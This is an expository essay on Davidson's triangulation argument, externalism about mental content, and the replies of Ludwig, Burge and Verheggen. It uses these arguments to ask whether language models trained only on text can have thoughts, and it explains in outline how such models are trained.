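# Davidson's Triangulation, Swampman and Whether Text-Trained Models Can Think

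## What is a thought about something, and what is a text-trained model?

Donald Davidson (1917–2003) was an American philosopher of language, action and mind who spent the last part of his career at Berkeley. He argued that no creature can think entirely on its own or without a past. Triangulation is his name for the three-way relation between two creatures and the world they both respond to. Swampman is an imagined physical duplicate of Davidson that forms by chance in a swamp. He held that it would have no thoughts. Since his death, engineers have built large language models, computer systems that learn from enormous amounts of text and can answer questions, write essays and hold conversations. Whether such a system could think, on Davidson's view, depends on what it takes for a thought to be about something and on what goes into a language model.

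### Beliefs and their contents

Suppose Ana sees something small and grey dart across the kitchen and comes to believe that there is a mouse behind the chair. Her brother, who has set a trap there, hopes that there is, and their lodger fears that there is. Philosophers call belief, hope and fear propositional attitudes, which are mental states directed at something that can be true or false. These three attitudes have the same content, that there is a mouse behind the chair. The content determines how things must be in the kitchen for Ana's belief to be true and her brother's hope to be fulfilled. An itch has no content in this sense, because it can't be true or false.

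Now suppose the grey thing was a rolled-up sock. Ana's belief is false, but it is still about a mouse. So a theory of content has to explain what makes a state of Ana's about mice, without requiring a mouse to be present every time she is in that state.

Having one belief also requires having many others. Davidson (2001), using a similar example of a mouse and a chair in *Subjective, Intersubjective, Objective*, doubts that anyone could have a belief like Ana's without also believing, truly, that a mouse is a small four-footed mammal and that people sit on chairs. He also doubts that there is an exact list of the further beliefs she needs. But she needs many, and most of them have to be true, or there would be no reason to describe her mistake as one about a mouse.

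### Twin Earth

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Externalism About the Mind* defines externalism as the view that what goes on inside a person's body does not always, by itself, determine what goes on in that person's mind. The kind that matters here is externalism about content, the claim that what a person thinks depends partly on things outside the person. On this view, whatever makes Ana's belief a belief about mice need not lie entirely inside Ana.

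The best-known argument for it comes from the American philosopher Hilary Putnam, in his 1975 essay "The Meaning of 'Meaning'". He imagines a planet, Twin Earth, that matches Earth in almost every respect. The liquid in its lakes and taps looks and tastes like water and quenches thirst, but it is a different compound with a long formula that Putnam shortens to XYZ. In 1750, chemists on neither planet can tell the two liquids apart. Oscar, who lives on Earth, has a double on Twin Earth with the same appearance, feelings and interior monologue. Each of them points at a glass and says "water". Putnam holds that even in 1750 Oscar's word applies to H2O and his double's to XYZ, though their scientists would need about another fifty years to find this out.

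Putnam argues from how people explain such a word. Someone who points to a glass and says "this is water" intends the word to cover whatever is the same liquid as the stuff in the glass. It takes investigation to find out what counts as the same liquid, and the speaker may not know the answer. Putnam uses this against two assumptions he finds in nearly all earlier theories of meaning. The first is that knowing what a word means is just being in a certain inner state. The second is that a word's meaning determines which things it applies to. If both were true, "water" would have to apply to the same stuff for any two people in the same inner state. It does not for the Oscars, so at least one of the assumptions is false.

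Oscar's double could not match him molecule for molecule, because human bodies consist largely of water. Another of Putnam's examples avoids this problem. Putnam says he cannot tell an elm from a beech, but when he says "elm" he still refers to elms, because he relies on other people in his community who can tell the trees apart. On a planet where speakers had switched the two words, an exact duplicate of Putnam would refer to beeches when he said "elm".

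Putnam was writing about words, but Colin McGinn and Tyler Burge soon extended his point to thoughts, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Internalism and Externalism in the Philosophy of Mind and Language* recounts. We report a belief with a sentence ("Oscar believes that water is wet"), and the meaning of that sentence gives the content of the belief. If facts about H2O make Oscar's sentence true, and facts about XYZ make his double's sentence true, the two men are expressing different beliefs, no matter how similar their brains are.

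Burge added a case that depends on other people's usage rather than on chemistry. A man believes that he has arthritis in his thigh. Arthritis affects only the joints, so he is wrong, but his belief is still about arthritis because he defers to doctors and will accept their correction. Burge then imagines the same man, unchanged in body and habits, in a community whose doctors use "arthritis" for a wider range of ailments. Burge argues that the man would then have a different belief, which would be true. Philosophers call this social externalism, because the community's usage helps determine the content of the belief. In perceptual externalism, the thinker's own causal contact with things plays this role.

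Thoughts are still in the head on this view. Davidson compares them to sunburn. Red skin counts as sunburn only if the sun caused it, so an identical patch with another cause would not be sunburn. Yet the sunburn is entirely on the skin.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists several ways philosophers resist these arguments. Tim Crane replies to Burge that the patient has the same dispositions in both communities, so he has the same concept in both, and it was never quite the concept of arthritis. Some philosophers distrust all verdicts about imaginary planets. Others accept the examples but hold that the Oscars still share a kind of content, called narrow content, that depends only on a thinker's present internal state.

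There is also a worry about self-knowledge, because if Oscar cannot tell water from XYZ, he may not know which of them he is thinking about. Davidson answers that whatever fixes the content of Oscar's thought also fixes the content of his belief about what he is thinking, so the two cannot mismatch in the way the worry supposes. That seems right as far as it goes. Oscar can know that he is thinking about what he calls "water" without knowing its chemical composition.

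### Davidson's interpreter

Davidson came to externalism differently. He said he generally distrusted thought experiments about what we would say in conditions that never arise, although he invented Swampman. He preferred to start from how people actually learn words and understand one another. Verheggen (2018), in *Davidson's Semantic Externalism*, traces the beginnings of Davidson's externalism to his early work on radical interpretation, the task of understanding a speaker whose language one does not know at all.

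Such an interpreter can often tell that a speaker holds a sentence true, and can see what is going on nearby when he does. But his holding it true depends on both what the sentence means and what he believes. If she knew either one, she could work out the other, but at the start she knows neither. Davidson's solution is the principle of charity, which he adapted from W. V. Quine. The interpreter should assume that the speaker is mostly consistent and mostly right about the plain facts around him. She can then work out what his simplest sentences mean from the circumstances that regularly prompt them.

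In Davidson's example, a speaker says "raton" each time a mouse appears in good light, and an interpreter concludes, for now, that he means and believes that a mouse is present. If he says it just as reliably when squirrels appear, she has misread him. If he says it at a clockwork mouse, she can open it up, show him the mechanism and watch what he does next. After enough of these trials, she has an interpretation. Davidson holds that what a fully informed interpreter could learn about what a speaker means and believes "is all there is to learn".

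Davidson's interpretivism holds that to have thoughts is to be a creature whose thoughts a suitably informed interpreter could work out. A critic can grant that interpreters discover beliefs in this way and still deny that having a belief consists in what they would find. Davidson replies that we have no other way to understand what a belief is, and that a state no interpreter could ever identify would not be a belief.

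From the interpreter's procedure he draws the idea on which most of his later work rests, that in the simplest cases a belief is about what causes it. "Causes" here means what normally causes beliefs of that kind. A sock caused Ana's belief, but mice, and not socks, have been behind her use of "mouse" over the years, and that is why her mistake is about a mouse. (Which link in the causal chain counts, the mouse itself or the light that reaches her eye, is a further problem, and triangulation is Davidson's solution to it.)

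Davidson restricts the idea to simple cases because people can have beliefs about things they have never encountered. A person may know only from books that a guanaco is a South American relative of the camel. Davidson allows that she has beliefs about guanacos, and that their content comes from her other concepts, such as llama, camel and animal. But he insists that somewhere along the line there must be direct exposures to things, which "anchor thought and language to the world". She has met other animals, whereas a system that learned everything from text would have had no direct exposure to the things any of its words describe.

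### How engineers make a language model

A language model is an artificial neural network, which is a set of simple computing units joined by connections with adjustable numerical weights. It works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed list. Given a sequence of tokens, the network computes the probability that each token on the list comes next.

*The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2026) uses the line "To be or not to __". Suppose the list holds 50,000 tokens. An untrained network might give each of them about the same probability, so "be" gets 0.00002. Training scores the network on the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. The score is usually the negative logarithm of that probability, so here it is about 10.8, and a perfect score would be zero. An algorithm then slightly adjusts all the weights in the direction that would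 have lowered the score. After training on a vast number of passages, the network may give "be" a probability of 0.98, which lowers the score to about 0.02. To produce text, the network picks a likely next token, adds it to the passage and repeats the step.

Most lines can end in more than one way. After "The mouse ran behind the __", a trained network will spread its probability over "chair", "sofa", "fridge" and so on. The right answer is whatever the writer of the passage put next, and no actual mouse is involved.

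This stage is pretraining, and its text can run to trillions of words from websites, books and articles. In post-training, developers first train the network further on sample exchanges that show it how to follow instructions and keep up a conversation. Next, people rank its responses, and further training shifts the weights towards the kinds of response they ranked highly. Many recent models are also trained on problems whose answers a program can check, such as those in mathematics or coding, and learn to write out intermediate steps before they answer. According to heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*, a news article on that year's International AI Safety Report, developers increasingly look to post-training for gains in ability.

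A language model's training objective does not by itself settle whether the model can reason or believe anything. A common argument holds that because engineers train language models to predict tokens, predicting tokens is all they do, so they cannot reason or have beliefs. Millière and Buckner call this the redescription fallacy. The argument leaves out post-training, which adjusts the network for other ends, and it confuses the objective that shaped a system with a full description of what the system can do. A network may learn to translate or do arithmetic because that helps with prediction. This does not show that language models have beliefs.

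### Three systems under one name

People use "language model" for at least three different things, and an argument that holds for one may fail for another.

The network that pretraining produces is called a base model, and it continues text. Given a question, it may answer or add more questions, because lists of questions are common on the internet. It is connected to mice only through people who wrote about them.

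Most users interact with the post-trained chatbot, whose weights also depend on how people reacted to its outputs. A rater who marks down the answer that mice lay eggs is responding to the model's output based on what she knows about mice. The base model never received this kind of correction.

A chatbot connected to a camera, a web browser, software tools or a robot body differs from a chatbot alone. It can receive inputs from things that nobody has described in words, and its outputs can change those things.

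The leading products of 2026 are equipped systems. InfoQ (2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September, fills in forms, installs and tests software, and deals with faults visible on a screen. OpenAI reported that it scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, against 65.7% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Leading models take in images and carry out multi-step tasks as agents, so it is out of date to describe them as systems that have only ever dealt in text.

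The text-only model, trained on nothing but text, is therefore a limiting case. It is still the right place to begin, because it isolates the philosophical question. When a model has a camera, it is easy to assume without argument that the camera supplies whatever was missing, and never to say what that was. If a text-only model could have beliefs about mice, then seeing mice is not necessary for having them. If it could not, we can ask exactly what a camera would add. The text-only model also raises the symbol grounding problem, which is the question of how a system's symbols can mean something for the system itself and not only for the people who read them. Davidson's conditions are more general than that problem, since they apply to anything that might think.

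The shared-world condition is that a creature can have thoughts only if it and another creature respond to the same things in the world and to each other's responses. The history condition is that a creature can have thoughts only if its words and beliefs came to be about things in the world through its past causal interactions with them.

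## What settles which thing in the world a thought is about?

Mice normally cause Ana's beliefs about mice, but a mouse across the room can affect her only through other events. Each time she has seen a mouse, light bounced off it into her eyes, cells in her retinas fired, and signals ran along her optic nerves. These events precede her beliefs about mice at least as regularly as mice do. If a belief is about its normal cause, something has to determine that this cause is the mouse rather than the light or the nerve signals.

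Davidson held that this takes a second creature. He argued for it in several essays, and "The Second Person" (1992) has the fullest version. (He also argued that a thinker needs company in order to grasp the possibility of being wrong. On the face of it, that is a separate argument.)

### Distance and width

In "The Emergence of Thought", Davidson describes the cause of a belief as "doubly indeterminate", in distance and in width. When a child sees a table and says "table", we can trace the word back through activity in her nerves, a pattern of light on her retinas, light crossing the room, the table and the carpenter who built it to the tree he used. The ambiguity of distance is that all of these are causes of what she says. Philosophers call the causes at the surface of the body proximal and the ones out in the world distal.

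Davidson thinks the proximal cause would be the best candidate if we had to choose on causal grounds alone. He imagines a dog that salivates when a bell rings. The dog would also salivate without a bell if someone made the air near its ears vibrate in the same way, or stimulated the right nerve endings. The bell makes the dog salivate only if nothing interrupts the causal chain between them. Similarly, the right stimulation of the child's eyes always makes her say "table", while a table does so only in decent light and when she is looking.

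Width is the question of how much of the total cause matters. The thing in front of the child is a table, but it is also brown, wooden, flat on top and a piece of furniture. These features are all at the same distance from her, so fixing the distance does not tell us which of them her word is about. Further trials help a little. If she says "table" to a white plastic table but not to a brown wooden chair, her word is not about being brown or wooden. But suppose she has never seen a piano, and would say "table" if she did. Every table she has seen is also a table-or-piano, so those trials don't show which of the two she means. As Davidson writes in a late essay that Verheggen quotes, any set of causes "will have endless properties in common".

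Other externalists had mostly overlooked this difficulty. Verheggen points out that Putnam picks out the relevant cause of "water" with another word, "liquid", and that something must already have fixed what "liquid" applies to. Burge did notice the intermediate causes, and remarked that if we took a thought to be about arrays of light on the retina, we would have to describe its content in ways too complicated for anyone to have spelled out. "But complicated for whom?" Davidson asks. All the light patterns that come from cows have something in common, but we find it hard to say what it is without mentioning cows, because people naturally group cows together but not arrays of light.

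### How a child learns "table"

Davidson builds his solution on what people naturally group together. Suppose a child babbles and happens to make a sound like "table" near a table, and her father smiles and praises her. After this happens several times, she soon says it whenever she sees a table. Davidson finds three patterns of similarity in this example.

The child finds tables similar, which means only that she responds to them in the same way and does not yet imply that she has thoughts. Without a tendency like this, she could not apply what she learned from one table to the next. Her father also finds tables similar, so they stand out to him among everything around when she speaks. He finds her responses similar too. She may say "table" loudly one day and mumble it the next, but he hears the same word each time, so he looks for one kind of thing that prompts it.

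A line from the child towards what she is responding to and a line from her father towards what he is responding to meet at the table. A third line, between the child and her father, completes the triangle. Different light enters their eyes and stimulates different nerve endings, but the table is the common cause of both their responses. Davidson thinks this makes the table *the* stimulus, the thing she is responding to.

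Davidson deals with width more briefly. The part of the total cause that matters is the part that typically causes relevantly similar responses, and responses are relevantly similar because other people find them so. When the child says "table" to the piano, her father hears this as different from her earlier correct uses and corrects her. Over time, her groupings come to match his.

For this to work, the father must respond to both the table and the child's word, and the child must respond to both the table and his praise. They must also tend to group things in similar ways from the start. If the child naturally grouped tables with thunderclaps and the smell of soup, her father would find no pattern in what she said and would not know when to praise her. So Davidson concludes that nobody can be a speaker unless there are others "enough like oneself". He admits that the story about babbling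 and rewards is amateur psychology, but he only needs it to show that different people generalise in similar ways.

Davidson holds that the triangle is necessary for thought but not sufficient. Fish in a school react almost instantly to one another's movements. Some monkeys have different calls for snakes, eagles and lions, and those that hear a call climb, run or hide accordingly, sometimes without having seen the danger themselves. Davidson counts both cases as triangulation but denies that the animals have beliefs, which he thinks also require language.

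### Why he thinks a solitary creature's responses settle nothing

Davidson holds that it is settled what a creature is responding to only if another creature is in turn responding to it. Nothing about a lone creature's behaviour, however complex, makes its responses concern tables rather than events on its skin. Davidson says explicitly that he is not asking how to verify what a creature is responding to. His problem therefore differs from that of a detective who cannot discover which of two suspects fired a gun, although one of them did.

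This follows naturally from Davidson's interpretivism. If everything an interpreter could learn about the lone creature's behaviour and surroundings leaves the choice of cause open, no further fact inside the creature can settle it. He also argues from similarity. We say a creature treats two stimuli as alike when it responds to them alike. But any two responses are alike in some ways and different in others, and in "Three Varieties of Knowledge" he says that only an observer can provide the standard for comparing them.

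But this argument has a gap. Imagine a woman who has always lived alone on an island. A sailor she does not know exists watches her through a telescope. He finds coconuts similar and her responses to them similar, and his line meets hers at the coconut. If the convergence of two lines were all that mattered, the sailor would have given her responses an object just by looking at them. It is hard to see why he would even need to be there, since what he would have found similar is the same either way. Davidson accepts that we may see a creature that communicates with nobody as responding to an objective world, but he says we would not be justified in attributing thoughts about that world to it. He wants the creature itself to be able to use the triangle, which is a further demand that the geometry of common causes does not support.

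### Do two creatures share only one cause?

The argument also depends on the lines meeting in only one place, which Kirk Ludwig, a philosopher at Indiana University, denies. In *Triangulation Triangulated* (2011), he restates the argument in numbered steps and focuses on the claim that adding a second creature singles out one common cause. He allows Davidson to use only what he calls the basic facts, which are facts about how creatures behave in their surroundings, described without mentioning thought or meaning.

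His example is two people watching the news who cry out at the same moment. The screen caused both cries, but so did the signal that reached the set, the broadcast from the studio and the distant event that the cameras filmed. Each of these is a common cause of a common response. Television differs from other cases only in that people built the chain of causes and can easily trace it. Whatever two people both respond to has causes of its own, and those are common causes too. The carpenter who made the table, for example, is a common cause of the child's word and her father's. Looking for what is *consistently* the common cause doesn't help, because if the two viewers watch the news every evening, a similar chain leads to their responses every evening.

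Davidson once suggested choosing "the nearest mutual cause of the joint reaction", which would rule out the carpenter. But Ludwig (2020) observes in *Triangulating on Thought and Norms* that for two people watching the news on a sofa, the nearest mutual cause is the light just in front of the screen, and they are hardly thinking about that. A defender of Davidson could answer that thoughts about the news are not among the simplest cases. People learn to have them only after they have learned about things in the room, much as someone learns about guanacos from books. That seems a fair answer, but Davidson's own example of a bell is harder to answer. When two people in a room hear a bell ring, the nearest mutual cause of their responses is arguably the sound wave spreading through the room, yet we would say they are responding to the bell.

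The trouble is worse for kinds of cause. The child's retina and her father's are separate objects, so no particular event on a retina belongs to both causal chains, but the same *kind* of event may well occur in both. A theory of what "table" means has to cover many tables on many occasions, so it needs a common kind of cause, and kinds of stimulation are candidates again. Ludwig adds that the basic facts do not single out the kinds that strike us as natural. They fit equally well with some long disjunction (A or B or C, and so on), provided that a rough law connects it with the response. We face the same choice over which of the two creatures' responses count as the same.

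Davidson would presumably reply that people find tables similar and do not find those disjunctions similar. Ludwig agrees that this is how we interpret one another. But he thinks Davidson cannot use it here, because what an interpreter finds similar is a psychological fact about the interpreter, not one of the basic facts. The reply also assumes that the other creature groups things as we do, which is a safe assumption about other humans but an empirical one. An animal that relied on smell, or detected changes in magnetic fields, might group things very differently, and nothing in the concept of thought seems to bar it from thinking.

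Davidson might accept the remaining ambiguity, since he allows that several schemes of interpretation may fit a speaker equally well and compares them to different scales for measuring temperature. Ludwig replies that if two creatures can have thoughts despite the ambiguity, so can one. The second creature was supposed to be necessary because ambiguity would make thought impossible. This seems to me the hardest of Ludwig's points to answer, because the more ambiguity Davidson tolerates in the pair, the less reason he has to deny thoughts to the woman on the island.

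### Burge on perception without a partner

Burge agreed with Davidson that normal causes help to fix content, but he did not think it took two creatures to pick them out. In his 2010 book *Origins of Objectivity*, he argues that a single animal's perceptual system already does this. According to Schwarz's *Review of Tyler Burge*, Burge holds that perception is the most basic kind of representation, and that an organism attributes properties to things around it when it perceives them. A suitable causal relation to its surroundings is enough for this, so the organism needs neither language nor knowledge of what makes something a thing of the relevant sort.

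Much of the case rests on perceptual constancy. A table one metre wide takes up about 28 degrees of your field of vision from two metres away and about 14 degrees from four, but it does not seem to have shrunk by half. The visual system combines the size of the image with cues about distance, so the size you perceive matches the table's actual size even as the image changes. No single pattern on the retina is therefore the regular cause of seeing a table of that size.

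Davidson could say again that the many different patterns form a class, and that only human observers find it unnatural. But here, which cause matters seems not to depend on observers. A jumping spider, which hunts alone, leaps at flies from various distances, so the images on its retinas vary. To explain why its leaps succeed, we have to mention where the fly is. Catching the fly feeds the spider, whether or not anyone finds flies similar. Burge does not define representation in terms of such benefits, however. According to *Critical notice of Origins of Objectivity, by Tyler Burge* (2012), he holds that representations by their nature can be correct or incorrect, and that we cannot replace them with reliable causal links or biological function.

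Davidson leaves little room for such a view. In his introduction to *Subjective, Intersubjective, Objective*, he says that to perceive that it is snowing is, in the right circumstances, for the falling snow to cause one, through the senses, to believe that it is snowing. On this account, nothing between the cause and the belief could already be about the snow. If Burge is right that there is a level between causes and beliefs that is already about things in the world, the problem of distance may be solved before beliefs are involved.

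Even if the spider's perception is of something out in the world, the question of width remains, because it is unclear whether the spider perceives that thing as a fly, as food or as a small moving body. Davidson's subject was belief, which involves concepts, so he could accept everything Burge says about spiders and still ask what makes the child's word mean "table" and not "table or piano".

### Myers and Verheggen's defence

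Robert Myers and Claudine Verheggen defended Davidson in their 2016 book *Donald Davidson's Triangulation Argument*, and Verheggen wrote the part on thought and language. Sultanescu (2020) explains in *Introduction* that Verheggen's reading is new because she finds a single argument in Davidson where most readers find two, one about what fixes content and one about the concept of objectivity (the idea that things may not be as one takes them to be). Verheggen argues that a speaker's words cannot have a fixed content unless the speaker has that concept, and that nobody can have it without talking to someone else.

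Verheggen gives up Davidson's claim about distance. Davidson thought that it is because two lionesses stalking a gazelle watch both the gazelle and each other that we can say they are reacting to the gazelle and not to their own sensory stimulation. Verheggen thinks we can say the same of an animal that triangulates with nobody, and that the distance problem "is not a problem". A lone creature can look at a table, look away and look back, or walk round it and touch it. This brings her close to Burge on distance. The television example also loses its force, since she no longer relies on two lines meeting at a point.

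Verheggen bases her argument on width, which she calls the aspect problem. She agrees with Ludwig that adding more creatures does not solve this problem by itself. If ten people say "table" in front of the same tables, the tables still have endless properties in common, and nothing about the ten responses selects one of them. Verheggen concludes that the speakers must select one themselves. Suppose one person calls a low bench a table and another objects. They can talk it over and settle whether the word covers benches. Once they have, it is no longer up to either of them whether the thing in the next room is a table. A lone creature could draw the line wherever it liked, and whatever seemed right to it would be right.

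An obvious objection is that people who can talk it over already have thoughts. Verheggen accepts that her account is circular, but denies that the circle is vicious. She argues that thought requires language, other speakers and a grasp of objectivity, and does not try to build thought out of something simpler. *Donald Davidson's Triangulation Argument*, a review that shares its title with the book, asks how much this "rich and complex circle" includes, and warns that if it is too rich, "the argument is lost". A circular account can still state a true necessary condition, but it will do little to persuade someone who thinks that a lone creature could have thoughts, because it does not start from facts that both sides accept.

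The same reviewer points out that rats and many other species form maps of their surroundings, and that animals can correct perceptual errors by recalibrating. Verheggen responds that such abilities do not supply the fine distinctions between aspects that concepts need. That may be true of rats, but it is a claim about what animals can do, and the reviewer notes that Davidson argues from the concept of thought alone, without engaging with what psychologists have found.

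### Robin and Friday

Ludwig replied to the book with a story about a castaway. Robin wakes up alone on an island. She gathers food, builds a shelter and lays out stones on the beach in the shape of "HELP". If anyone came, she would produce what sounded like fluent English. To ensure that she has never dealt with another person, Ludwig supposes that she is a physical duplicate of someone, formed by chance. Suppose also that a radically different interpretation of her fits all her actual and possible behaviour as well as the obvious one does, and that this is why we hesitate to say she has definite thoughts.

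Suppose Friday came about in the same way on the other side of the island. He too has an obvious interpretation and a radical one. When the two meet and start talking, their obvious interpretations fit together, as expected. Ludwig suggests that the radical ones should fit together as well. If they do, meeting Friday hasn't ruled out either interpretation of Robin, and Robin's thoughts are no more definite than before.

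Whether the radical interpretations fit together probably depends on what they are. Suppose that on the radical reading Robin's "table" is about stimulation of her own eyes, and Friday's is about stimulation of his. When she says "That's a table" and he says "No, it's a crate", they are not disagreeing, because each is talking about a different pair of eyes. An interpreter would have to treat most of their apparent disagreements as misunderstandings, which counts against the reading. So a partner may help to exclude proximal causes. Now suppose that both of them mean "table or piano" by "table". Their conversations go smoothly until someone finds a piano, and if the disjunction included something harder to find than a piano, they might never come across it. Ludwig's point therefore still holds for width, which is the part of the problem that Verheggen needs a partner to solve.

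In *Replies to Kirk Ludwig and Alexander Miller*, Verheggen (2020) answers that Ludwig has misunderstood the project. She says he compares two patterns of behaviour from the outside and asks what the second contains that the first lacks. In her view, an onlooker could not interpret even the pair without joining in, since he too would have to settle which aspects of things their words were about. She thinks the question has to be how things stand from the speakers' own point of view. She therefore grants the lone creature thoughts for the sake of argument, then argues that it could never acquire the concept of objectivity and so could not have had thoughts after all. She says the same starting point leads to no such contradiction with a pair.

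Ludwig also questions an assumption behind the whole debate, that something we can specify independently must determine what a thought is about. Perhaps being about things is a basic feature of minds that nothing else explains. Verheggen answers that philosophers should not give up too soon on explaining it. This is reasonable advice, but it gives no reason to think the explanation will involve a second person.

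Verheggen's reply meets the charge that a second body adds nothing to the pattern of behaviour, because she never claimed that it did. But the defence no longer rests on common causes. Davidson began with a dog, a bell and a child, and with facts about causes that his opponents could accept. Verheggen's version depends on the claim that a creature on its own could never tell being right from seeming to itself to be right.

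## Why would having beliefs require communicating with someone else?

Verheggen claims that a lone creature could never tell being right from seeming to itself to be right. Davidson made a similar claim earlier, in "Rational Animals" (1982). His three-step argument there, and again in "Three Varieties of Knowledge" (1991), starts from what a believer has to understand about her own beliefs and does not rely on common causes.

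1. To have a belief, a creature must grasp that the belief could be false.
2. To grasp that, it must have the concept of a belief and the concept of objective truth, which is the idea that things are a certain way whatever anyone thinks about them.
3. A creature can get the concept of objective truth only by communicating with another creature.

If all this is right, a creature that has never communicated with another has no beliefs. It has no hopes, fears or intentions either, since these depend on beliefs. Davidson puts the word "argument" in quotation marks and says his reasoning is open to challenge at several points.

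Davidson means communication through language, but he does not require the speakers to share one. If the world had only two speakers, one of English and one of Sherpa, he thinks they could understand each other without either ever using the other's words. He also does not hold that every thought needs a sentence to express it.

### The coin in the pocket

Suppose a man believes there is a coin in his pocket. He empties the pocket and is surprised to find no coin. Davidson points out that to be surprised, the man has to notice that he thought there was a coin and that he was wrong, which requires a belief about a belief. Otherwise, one belief could replace the other without his noticing any conflict.

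Being startled is different from being surprised. A loud bang makes a newborn baby jump, although she had no belief about whether there would be one. Davidson needs the distinction because a creature with no thoughts could still flinch or freeze when something sudden happens, and if that counted as surprise, surprise would not be evidence of belief.

Davidson then extends the argument to all believers. Having any belief about coins and pockets requires having many beliefs, and nobody could have them without being open to surprise about some of them. He concludes that every believer must have the concept of a belief. He does not mean that people always reflect on what they think. The man with the coin need not have thought about his belief before he emptied his pocket, but he must be able to think of it as true or false depending on whether the coin was there, however sure he felt.

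Generalizing from this case to all beliefs is less secure than it looks. Suppose the man finds his pocket empty and immediately looks on the table. He has changed his mind about where the coin is because of what he found, and he could do this by thinking about coins, pockets and tables without thinking about beliefs. Davidson would say that the man must at least be able to think about beliefs, but the example does not show why.

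"Three Varieties of Knowledge" gives the example of a sunflower that turns towards an artificial light. We can say that the sunflower has made a mistake, but we don't credit it with a false belief about the sun, because it cannot *think* that it has made a mistake. The example shows that responding to the wrong thing is not enough for having a false belief, but it doesn't show what else is needed. That might be the concept of truth, or it might be the ability to combine several pieces of information and change course when they conflict, which dogs have and sunflowers lack.

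### Bolted to the earth

Davidson's argument involves other people because he claims that the concept of truth comes only from communication. Communication would be *enough* for having this concept. If Ana says there is a mouse behind the chair and her brother says there isn't, they disagree only if they have the same chair in mind and both accept that one of them is wrong. People who can disagree in this way have the idea of a world that doesn't depend on what either of them thinks.

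Davidson also needs the claim that nothing else would be enough, but he writes, "I confess I do not know how to show this." He adds that he has no idea how else a creature could arrive at the concept, and he offers an analogy with surveying instead of an argument.

From one point on a riverbank, a surveyor can find the direction of a tree on the other side but not its distance. To find the distance, she walks along the bank and sights the tree again. If she walks a distance b, and her two lines of sight make angles α and β with the bank, the tree is b / (cot α + cot β) from the bank. For a walk of 100 metres, the tree is about 284 metres away if both angles are 80 degrees, and 50 metres away if both are 45 degrees.

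Davidson imagines being bolted to the earth, and so unable to take the second sighting. He might still deal successfully with the objects around him, but he would have "no way of giving content to the question where they were". He means that he could not find out their distance, and that even the idea of it would be empty for him. A creature that has never communicated is in a similar position with regard to truth. It has only one view of things and nothing to compare it with, so it has no use for the thought that things may not be as they seem. Another speaker supplies the second view, and language is the baseline between the two.

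The surveying analogy fails in an important way, because a surveyor can take both sightings alone by walking from one place to the other. So Davidson has to explain what another creature adds that a second sighting by the same creature does not.

### When two creatures' reactions come apart

Davidson comes closest to an explanation in "The Emergence of Thought" (1997). Some monkeys have different calls for different predators. Suppose one of them has learned that when its neighbour gives the eagle call, there is an eagle overhead. One day the neighbour gives the call at a falling leaf, and the listener looks up and sees no eagle. Davidson thinks the possibility of error comes from occasional failures like this. Each animal has come to link the other's reactions with things in the world, and now a reaction has occurred without the thing that usually goes with it.

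Davidson takes the idea from Wittgenstein, who distinguished following a rule from merely thinking one is following it. The idea doesn't make the majority infallible, since the neighbour may have been right and the listener may have looked up too late. Davidson says that agreement does not define truth but "creates the space for its application".

The monkeys already have all this, but Davidson denies that they have beliefs, so on his view a failed expectation is not enough for the concept of error. Fish form a triangle by instinct and monkeys partly by learning, but in both cases it is a bare triangle, without language. Speakers can also tell each other things that are true or false. The monkey that finds no eagle cannot say "That was a leaf", and its neighbour cannot reply "No, it was an eagle, and it's behind the hill now." Two speakers who say these things are disputing a single claim.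 Davidson adds that each must know that the other has the same object in mind, and he thinks that only creatures who interpret each other's speech can know this.

Davidson also sets a high standard for what counts as language. You could train a mouse with the right vocal cords to say "cheese", he remarks, but the word would mean nothing when the mouse said it. (A chatbot can say "I was wrong" when a user corrects it, but that doesn't settle whether it has checked its words against a world it shares with the user.) Even names and simple predicates joined by "and" and "not" are not enough. He associates thought with languages that have something like "some" and "all", because only such languages provide positive evidence that a speaker is attributing properties to objects.

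But this doesn't explain where the concept of truth comes from. The bare triangle contains mismatches but no concept of truth. Speakers do have the concept, but anyone who can assert and deny things already has it, so their conversation doesn't show how they got it. Davidson more or less accepts this. He says we have one vocabulary for mindless nature and another for thinkers, but none for the stages in between, when a mind is still forming. His case that communication is the only source of the concept therefore depends heavily on there being no rival source.

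### Arthur and other solitary creatures

An obvious alternative to communication is discovering one's mistakes alone. The philosopher Donald Weiss invented an example, which Davidson quotes at length. Arthur is a superdog from another planet who hatches on Earth. He has no language and has never met another creature, though people watch him through one-way mirrors. He heats metals in a fire and hammers them into shape. One day he heats a shiny new metal, but it is as hard to work as it was when cold. He tries again, more slowly, with the same result. He paces about, then sits still for fifteen minutes. Then he leaps up, piles wood on the fire and heats the metal again, and this time he can hammer it into shape.

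Weiss thinks the observers now have strong evidence that Arthur has reflected on his own beliefs. Davidson objects to the loaded language of the description, but he agrees that the question is whether Arthur is surprised, and that if he is, Arthur has beliefs and thoughts about those beliefs. Since Davidson concludes that only communicators have thoughts, he has to deny that Arthur is surprised. He says that a creature may learn, generalise and change its behaviour in ways that keep it alive without grasping the difference between what it believes and what is true.

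This is hard to accept in Arthur's case. An animal that is merely startled jumps and then settles down. Arthur returns to the problem after a quarter of an hour and corrects what went wrong by making the fire hotter. The natural explanation is that he expected the metal to soften, saw that it hadn't and worked out why. The fact that a machine could be built to pause and then raise the temperature doesn't count against this explanation, because a machine could also be built to copy any person who solves a problem without speaking. Davidson rejects the explanation because Arthur has never talked to anyone, but whether that matters is the point in dispute.

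Arthur is fictional, and Davidson distrusts verdicts about imaginary cases. In the introduction to his 2001 collection, he says that his considerations are nothing like a proof and depend partly on "what I think we know about creatures like us". Perhaps his claim concerns only creatures that learn to think as human children do, in which case Arthur would not be a counterexample. But then the claim would not state a condition on thought in general, and we could not use it to judge whether something very different from a human being can think.

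Davidson argues that a "pure" Robinson Crusoe, who has never communicated with anyone, could not have beliefs. His claim does not require a thinker to have company now, so a shipwrecked sailor who learned to speak as a child can go on thinking alone for the rest of his life.

### Ludwig on taking a second look

Ludwig classes this as a transcendental argument, which tries to show that something must be so because thought would otherwise be impossible. He points out that Davidson relies on an unstated premise, that a creature can have the concept of error only if its life includes occasions on which it could apply the concept correctly. The same requirement explains why the person bolted to the earth has no concept of distance.

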